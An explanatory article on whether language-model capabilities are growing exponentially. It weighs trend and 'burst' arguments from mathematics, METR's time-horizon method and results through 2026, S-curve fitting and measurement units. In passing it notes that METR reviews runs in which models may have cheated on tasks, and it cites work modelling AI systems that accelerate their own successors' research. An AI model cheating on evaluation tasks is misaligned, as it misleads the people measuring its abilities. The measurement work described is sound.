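# Will language models keep improving exponentially? The evidence, and the comparison with progress in mathematics

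## The question and the argument from mathematics

Large language models are the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By several measures, their abilities have grown exponentially since 2019, multiplying by roughly the same factor in each equal period. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can project that growth forward, and if so how far.

One argument against projecting exponential improvement into the future comes from mathematics. On a familiar account, a new idea opens a field, mathematicians quickly prove the results it has brought within reach, and progress then slows until somebody has another idea. If language models improve in the same way, a few years of fast progress are little evidence of how fast later progress will be. The argument concerns the research that makes the models better, and uses mathematics as an example of research that depends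 on ideas. It does not concern the models' own work in mathematics, which has now settled some well-known open problems.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (2024), a survey for mathematicians, that the network takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. To write an answer, the software repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

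Developers set the parameters in two main stages. In pre-training, they run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and compare its predicted probabilities for each token with the token that follows. If the network gave that token a probability of one quarter, its error is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits; if it gave a probability of one half, the error is 1 bit. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The network picks up whatever regularities improve its predictions, including those of grammar and arithmetic, without anyone programming them in. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute, and it is the usual measure of the size of a training run.

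Pre-training produces fluent text that may not be true. Buzzard's survey gives an example from 2023, in which ChatGPT tried to prove that infinitely many prime numbers end in 7 by adapting Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The adapted proof relies on the claim, which ChatGPT stated with full confidence, that certain numbers ending in 7 must have a prime factor that also ends in 7. This is false because a number ending in 7 may have no such factor. For example, 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

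Reasoning training, which developers have used on a large scale since 2024, addresses this weakness. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for good results and adjusts itself to get more of them. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each with a long chain of working. A checker rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer, and the algorithm makes the tokens in those attempts more probable. The method works best where a computer can do the checking. A computer can easily check a whole-number answer, but a two-page proof in English needs a human marker, as Buzzard pointed out in the lecture *Will Computers prove theorems?* (2025). If the model instead writes the proof in the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step.

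### Exponential growth and S-curves

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period. In everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast", but exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% annual interest grow exponentially, with a doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) of 35 years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

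An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months equals 2^(t/4) after *t* months. The S-curve 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t/4)) also starts at 1 and has almost the same early growth, but it levels off at 100.

| Month | Doubling every four months | S-curve | Growth of the S-curve over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
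| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5-fold |
| 24 | 64 | 39 | 5.3-fold |
| 36 | 512 | 84 | 2.1-fold |
| 48 | 4,096 | 98 | 1.2-fold |

After a year the gap is under 7%, which a modest measurement error would hide. After four years the exponential quantity is about 42 times as large as the one following the S-curve. The S-curve reaches its inflection point, where it stops speeding up and begins to slow, in month 26 or 27, at half the ceiling. But its growth factor shrinks from the start, and by the inflection point the quantity is growing at a rate that would double it in eight months instead of four. After the inflection point comes the plateau, where the quantity rises little or not at all.

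The timing of the inflection point depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, it would come in month 53, and the first year's figures would look almost the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI systems that help build their successors. The path in its model also departs visibly from an exponential only as it nears its inflection point.

### The argument from the trend

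The case for projecting the growth forward runs as follows.

1. Several measures of what language models can do, among them the length of the tasks they complete, have grown by about the same factor in each equal period since 2019.
2. The causes of that growth are still at work.
3. When a quantity has grown steadily and the causes persist, its past rate is the best guide to its near future.
4. So language models will probably keep improving at about the same rate in the near future.

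Working scientists do reason this way. In slides for a 2025 talk, the mathematical physicist Michael Douglas describes progress in machine learning since about 2010 as rapid and accelerating, and adds, "Exponential growth implies that the future impact can be far larger." In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician bet that AI mathematics was "not about to reach a plateau". The mathematician based this bet on a narrower trend, that a much smaller model will be able to do next year what a large model can do this year.

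*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, offers a reason why steady progress in the past might be a guide to the future. AI research consists of many subproblems. Where progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a leap in any one of them has little effect. If twenty subproblems contribute equally, the total rises by 5% when one contribution doubles and falls by 5% when one stops.

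The paper also covers subproblems that are each useless without the rest. A leap in one of these also has little effect, because the others become the bottleneck. But the paper is about sudden leaps, and stalls have a different effect, because one stalled subproblem of this kind can hold back everything else. Averaging therefore protects a trend against stalls only to the extent that researchers can work around them. The paper itself makes an exception for a large enough change of paradigm, which could bring a new set of subproblems and a different rate of progress.

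### The argument from bursts

The opposing case also has a simple form.

1. Large improvements in language models depend on new ideas, and not only on more computing power and data.
2. Where progress depends on new ideas, results come in bursts: many soon after an idea, then few until the next one.
3. The speed of results during a burst carries no information about when the next idea will come.
4. The recent growth of language models may be such a burst.
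5. So a fast period is no evidence of a fast future.

The computer scientist Victor Lagerkvist gave an early version of the argument in *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, a short 2023 essay subtitled "A rant". He disputes the inference that human-level AI must be close because science advances exponentially and a chatbot is already doing well. He agrees that progress is not linear, since breakthroughs come in surges with years of smaller improvements between them. But many curves other than an exponential fit that pattern. And even if machine learning as a whole is surging, language models might not be advancing at the same pace.

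That much is sound, but the essay's further claim, that the gains look logarithmic because a modest improvement takes a vast increase in training data, needs qualifying. If a score rises by one point for every tenfold increase in data, and developers use ten times as much data every two years, the score rises by half a point a year. That growth is linear over time, which is slower than exponential, but this holds only for that score. The length of task a model can complete may grow quite differently. Lagerkvist also argues that if improvement were exponential, a single extra text would make a model noticeably better. This does not follow, because if performance doubled with every billion texts, one more text would raise it by less than a ten-millionth of one percent.

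Buzzard's published remarks do not make the mathematical version of the argument. The 2024 survey reports that computer scientists call progress "exponentially fast" and that "some would like to infer" that it will stay exponential for some time. Buzzard neither endorses nor rebuts this inference. In his December 2024 blog post *Can AI do maths yet?*, he wrote that with so much money going in, only a fool would bet on progress slowing soon.

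Buzzard was more guarded in July 2025, when several companies announced that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He wrote on the same blog that past performance was no guarantee of future results. AI had missed the gold boundary by one point in 2024 and exactly reached it in 2025, so a year's work had gained one point on a test of school methods. He called it "completely unjustified" to conclude from this that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to crack unsolved research problems. He was objecting to extrapolation from easy problems to hard ones, not proposing a theory of bursts. His objection soon looked weak, because the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which he recounted in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), came ten months later. Also in July 2025, Daniel Litt,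 a mathematician at the University of Toronto, similarly warned against "over-indexing on recent (amazing) progress" in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025).

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI research moves in bursts. It tracks the number of active research ideas across 36 years of computer science. The number follows an S-curve after each major advance, and each advance raises the ceiling. Late in the cycle, the number drops below the ceiling. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and severe after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The number of ideas about language models has already begun to fall, although the period since 2022 is, according to the paper, too short for a firm conclusion. These findings support the claim that ideas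 come in bursts, but they are much weaker evidence of a coming slowdown in the models, because a field can run short of new ideas while its products keep improving through more computing power and better engineering.

Bursts of progress don't rule out a smooth trend either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) contains a proof about a simplified case in which overall ability is the product of several components, each on its own S-curve. The product grows exponentially until the first component reaches its inflection point. Growth then weakens as the components level off one after another, and it stops after the last one does. In this model, only new breakthroughs can sustain exponential growth, and they can do so for as long as they add new components often enough. The dispute is therefore largely about how often new ideas arrive.

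The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that fundamental conceptual breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict by extrapolating past trends. It adds that if current systems have a limitation that only such a breakthrough can remove, overcoming it could take many years.

The models might begin to supply the ideas themselves, and mathematicians are watching for signs of this. A 2026 feature in Nature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, calls progress "astoundingly fast" but says the systems mostly rework techniques from the existing literature. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier wrote in August 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Such judgements date quickly, as Matt Baker describes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. A computer-checked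 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made one of his blog posts out of date, and a week later an AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem did the same to the next.

Even if every premise of the burst argument is true, its conclusion is too strong. If bursts last five years on average and each is equally likely to end at any moment, a current burst has an 82% chance of lasting another year, a 37% chance of lasting another five and a 14% chance of lasting another ten. The five-year average is invented, but with any average, the chance that a burst continues is high over a short enough period and falls as the period gets longer. Rapid progress now is therefore good evidence about the coming months but poor evidence about the distant future. This is compatible with the trend argument, which is only about the near future.

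### Whether, how fast and for how long

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether growth will continue, whether it will continue at the same rate, and for how long.

The claim that growth will continue is the easiest to defend and the least informative. Both quantities in the table are still rising in month 48, though over the past year one rose from 512 to 4,096 and the other from 84 to 98. A bet against an imminent plateau, like the one in the remarks on Erdős's conjecture, is only a bet that growth will continue.

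The rate of growth can change while growth continues. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, the quantity would still grow exponentially, but two years would multiply it by 8 instead of 64. The doubling time could also shorten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case in which AI systems gradually take over the research that improves them. Growth is then faster than exponential for a while, settles into a new exponential with a shorter doubling time, and finally levels off.

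The largest claims about the future assume that exponential improvement will last a long time, and this is the assumption with the least evidence. In his 2025 lecture Buzzard said that nobody really knows where the field will be in five years. He recalled that five years earlier people had thought it out of the question for a machine to score even one point at the Olympiad. A forecaster can be right about the rate of improvement and still be far wrong about the result. If doubling every four months stops after two years, a forecast that extends it to three years will be eight times too high.

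## Measured capability over time

The claim that language models improve exponentially rests largely on one series of measurements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research group, estimates the length of task that each leading model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. When METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, they lie close to a straight line. Other measures of the same models follow different curves, partly because they use different units.

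### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

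METR first times hired professionals, who have about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count about four attempts per task in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

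METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check any runs in which the model may have cheated. This produces a record of successes and failures on tasks of known length, to which METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The fitted number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and α sets the height of the curve. When p is one half the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

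h = 2^(α/β)

Jacob Hilton ran METR's public code and listed the fitted values of α and β for 14 models in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, α is 4.13 and β is 0.70. Its 50% horizon is therefore 2^(α/β) = 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. On the same curve, its predicted chance of success is 88% for an eight-minute task and 20% for a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes.

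A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour; models typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every task at the horizon. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

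The last step is to fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + D/d

where D is the release date, d is the doubling time and a is a constant. Two of Hilton's rows are enough for a rough check. The numbers for GPT-2, from 2019, give a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is about 1,500 times as long, which is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or one every seven months. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR makes no use of release dates when it estimates the horizons. Nothing in the method forces the points onto a line.

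### Results from 2019 to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. An exponential curve fitted their data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-curve because it had seen no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling.

In January 2026 METR revised the series in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It expanded the task set from 170 to 228, increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and remeasured 14 models.

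| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Among later models, the new tasks lowered the horizons of the older ones and raised those of the newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and so show a slightly different trend.

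The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. If the rate rose around 2024, no single exponential describes the whole series, and "the past rate" in the argument for projecting the trend could mean either the long-run rate or the rate since 2024. Two more years of growth would multiply the horizon by 13 at the long-run rate and by about 300 at the rate since 2024. The evidence for the higher rate is thin, because only 11 of the remeasured models had set a new record when they appeared.

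METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. But a commenter on the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, which presented the revision as proof of tenfold yearly growth, said that the 80% horizon barely changed after GPT-4, rose steeply as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model of 2025. If so, some of the recent fast growth in the 50% horizon may be noise.

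The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. A blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect it. An error that grows with task length would. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data.

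Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks, whereas outside that range difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. So a model needs a much smaller improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains. The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era. Their curve was also better than METR's at predicting success on tasks held back from the fitting.

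### Where the tests run out

A logistic curve locates the 50% point well only if there are plenty of tasks on both sides of it. METR's revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The leading models soon completed most of the long tasks.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, small features of the data can change the estimate a lot. For example, Lewis (2026) shows in *General capability* that changing the record so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. The better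 results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

METR had already called the revised task set "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report*. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The tasks could show that a model was beyond the reliable range but not how far beyond, so they could no longer show whether the trend was continuing, speeding up or slowing down.

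METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is roughly 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This rate falls between the two faster rates in the table, so on these figures the horizon was still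 growing in late 2026.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the gap to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to appear. A time horizon of a working week therefore applies to well-specified tasks with checkable results.

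Evidence from ordinary work points the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on tasks inside the two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert the estimates from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, and a constant ratio would not change the doubling time. More seriously, the gap widened between June and October because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections.

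METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculated time horizons from nine existing tests. It found similar exponential trends across fields but at very different levels, and in some fields models could replace people only on tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. The method also has limits outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that in tests of video understanding, the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed.

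### Test scores, a combined index and costs

Most measures of AI ability are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A score cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

Model scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, rose from near zero to as high as 100% in eight months. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

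These numbers do not show whether progress was exponential. A rise from 1% to 70.3% is a gain of 69 points, or a 70-fold increase in the score. In odds, meaning successes per failure, the increase is more than 230-fold. All three are correct, but none measures how much the model's reasoning improved. On the adapted setup, the score cannot rise next year, however much the models improve.

The research group Epoch AI tries to get round the ceiling by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis sets out the formula:

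score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. If a is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Epoch estimates all the values together from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on most of the benchmarks, but results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale. The index can therefore keep rising after scores on the old benchmark reach their maximum.

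Epoch AI's index has risen roughly in a straight line since 2023, with a steeper slope from 2024. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch once gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and now gives it 150, although the model has not changed. It is therefore meaningless to say that the index has doubled or is growing exponentially, but changes in its slope are still meaningful. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warned that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where reasoning training works best.

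METR's series sped up at about the same time, but Lewis doubts that this independently confirms the acceleration. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test reasoning. METR's set similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, and the acceleration in its series begins roughly where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. Steady improvement could therefore look like a sudden speed-up in both series. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce much the same data.

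A high rank on the index is also weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Individual tests can differ greatly from this average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, while a rate of 13-fold a year would have produced only a 47-fold fall over 18 months. Cost is measured in dollars, which have the same meaning throughout the series, so this decline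 is exponential in the plain sense. But it measures how fast an existing ability gets cheaper, and a field could keep cutting costs for years without reaching any new ability.

### Exponential in which unit?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so measuring exponential growth requires a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Time and money have such scales, but temperature in Celsius does not, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale either, and that someone who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is not 50% better at it than someone who scores 4.

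The objection also applies to time horizons, even though they are given in minutes. Minutes measure the length of a task, which could be related to the skill it takes in almost any way. Hilton shows how a linear gain in skill might produce exponential growth in the time horizon. The idea is that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step, and that the hardest step decides the outcome.

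1. Represent a task by n_T random numbers and a model by n_M random numbers, all from the same distribution. The model completes the task if its largest number is greater than the task's largest number.
2. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the largest of all. The model's chance of success is therefore p = n_M / (n_M + n_T).
3. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal n_M / n_T.
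4. Suppose that the number of draws for a task is proportional to its length, so that n_T = kt for some constant k. The chance of success is one half when n_M = kh, which makes the horizon h proportional to n_M. Substituting gives p = h / (h + t).

So if a model's horizon rises from one hour to two, its chance on a one-hour task rises from one half to two thirds.

Step 3 resembles the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which each player has a strength and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating used in chess is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, plus a constant. If models had ratings of this kind, each doubling of the time horizon would add 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the rating would rise linearly, by about 206 points a year.

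The derivation implies that β in METR's equation should equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, for every model. The values for the 14 models in Hilton's table range from 0.49 to 0.78, and most are somewhat below 0.69, as one would expect if METR's task lengths contain random errors. This is decent support for such a simple theory, though Hilton grants that the theory ignores failures on steps other than the hardest.

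Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI system an ability score on a log-odds scale, without converting it into minutes. Once shifted and rescaled, these scores match the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. Lewis finds that each additional six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon. The same results therefore show linear growth in ability score or share of tasks completed, but exponential growth in time horizon.

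The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Hilton that the logarithm is the artificial part. Strength in the Bradley–Terry model has a true zero and a direct meaning, because doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. Elo takes the logarithm of this quantity and adds arbitrary constants to match an older chess scale. Ord argues that linear progress in Elo "is really exponential progress in the raw quantity".

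Ord's theory of task length provides another unit, the chance of failure per minute. It treats a long task as a chain of short, equally hard steps in which one failure ruins the whole task. If a model has a 1% chance of failing in each minute, its 50% horizon is 69 minutes. Halving that chance to 0.5% doubles the horizon to about 138 minutes, even though success per minute rises only from 99% to 99.5%, which would look like almost nothing on a benchmark. In practice models can recover from some mistakes, so Ord regards the theory as a first approximation.

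Lewis prefers the logarithm because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's code, but few would call them ten times as skilled. Lewis also points out that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than the entire earlier history of AI. This is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out exponential growth in the horizon, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all its previous history.

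The choice of unit does not affect a forecast of the horizon. If the rating keeps rising by 206 points a year, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, so extending either line predicts the same task length on the same date. The unit does affect how remarkable the trend seems. "Skill will keep rising at a steady pace" sounds like a more modest assumption than "capability will keep exploding", though here they are the same assumption.

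For many purposes, task length is also the more useful quantity. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and Lewis concedes that a system that can do tasks twice as long is arguably twice as productive. A model that can handle a week-long project can also do work that can't be divided into one-hour pieces for a weaker model. But so far, task length has been only loosely related to productivity. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, estimates from METR's studies of how AI tools affect software developers' speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

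## Whether the data can tell an exponential from a levelling-off

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as they would if growth were exponential. But the early part of an S-curve is also nearly straight on that scale, so the good fit does not rule out a ceiling. One group of researchers has argued that the same data already show growth slowing.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

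The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, has the formula

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the date of the inflection point. Long before m, the term e^(−r(t − m)) is much larger than 1, so the curve almost coincides with the exponential

E(t) = K e^(r(t − m))

The gap between the exponential and the S-curve depends only on how close the S-curve is to its ceiling. When the S-curve has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential is 1 / (1 − s) times as high, and the S-curve's doubling time has lengthened by the same factor. The table shows this for a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

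| Share of the ceiling reached | Time from the inflection point | Exponential divided by S-curve | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 months before | 1.01 | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 13 months before | 1.11 | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 6 months before | 1.33 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 8 months |
| 75% | 6 months after | 4 | 16 months |

Measurement error easily hides the smaller gaps. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models, so one model's horizon can hardly distinguish the two curves before the inflection point. A series of models distinguishes them better, partly because the models' errors tend to go in the same direction. But METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. A record-setting model has also appeared only about once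 every three months, so only about four would appear while the quantity in the table rose from 10% of its ceiling to half.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate than the slowdown. Well before the inflection point, the data determine the growth rate r and the product K e^(−rm), but not the ceiling K and the inflection time m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged. So small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", according to METR.

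In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had data on only 12 frontier models. A two-parameter exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They expected curves with more parameters to overfit, following accidents in the data and predicting badly. They wrote that without signs of levelling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether the horizon would plateau. The risk of overfitting is a good reason to prefer the exponential for a short forecast, but it doesn't show whether the horizon has a ceiling.

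*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, reports that four kinds of trend fit the data about equally well: steady exponential growth in the horizon, two forms of accelerating growth, and a curve that levels off. With steady growth, the horizon reaches one month in September 2028 on average. The accelerating curves reach it in November 2027 and January 2028, and the curve that levels off almost never does. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data had almost no effect on the estimated date. The choice among these forecasts therefore depends mostly on what the forecaster already believed.

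### The argument that the inflection point has passed

In *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. They fit a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models and put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. The paper first appeared eight months later, in February 2026, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*

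The paper presents this as a correction to METR, which it says found that S-curves put the inflection point far in the future. But Kwa and colleagues claimed only that nobody could estimate the date. An S-curve fit that gives a definite date does not refute that claim, because fitting software returns a best-fitting date however poorly the data determine it.

The way the paper measures error also matters. It chooses the S-curve that minimises the average squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimises squared error in their logarithms. METR originally estimated horizons of 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. A 20% error is about one minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for the newer model. Once squared, the error for the newer model counts about 1,000 times as much. GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, has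 almost no influence on the fit.

The fit minimizes squared error in minutes, so the longest horizons, those of the 2025 models, have the most weight and largely determine where the curve bends. METR's errors are closer to a constant factor than to a constant number of minutes, so these horizons are also the most uncertain in minutes. Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better because it gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

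The paper also tests its curves only on the data used to fit them. An S-curve has three adjustable parameters, one more than an exponential. With a high enough ceiling, it can match any exponential as closely as needed over the period of the data. So if both are fitted by the same criterion, the best S-curve will fit those data at least as well as the best exponential, whether or not progress later levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that they test their models on the data used to fit them and that their models have more parameters. They also concede that their comparison with METR's line is not fair, because the two were fitted by different criteria.

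### Testing the implied ceiling

Later measurements provide a better test. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a date for the inflection implies a ceiling:

1. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's original series. Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes.
2. A curve that passes near both is at about 100 minutes on 6 June 2025.
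3. Its ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

A model had already exceeded this ceiling before the paper came out. On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. That estimate alone was weak evidence, since its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 719 minutes, more than three times the ceiling.

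METR measured Opus 4.6 with its revised tasks, which gave longer horizons for recent models, so the ceiling used for comparison should also come from revised horizons. These are 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If the horizon grew at a constant percentage rate between those two releases, it was about 156 minutes on 6 June 2025, which puts the ceiling at about 310 minutes. The horizon for Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that, and even the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours (318 minutes), is slightly above the ceiling. By late 2026 the reported horizon was about a 40-hour working week, roughly eight times even this higher ceiling.

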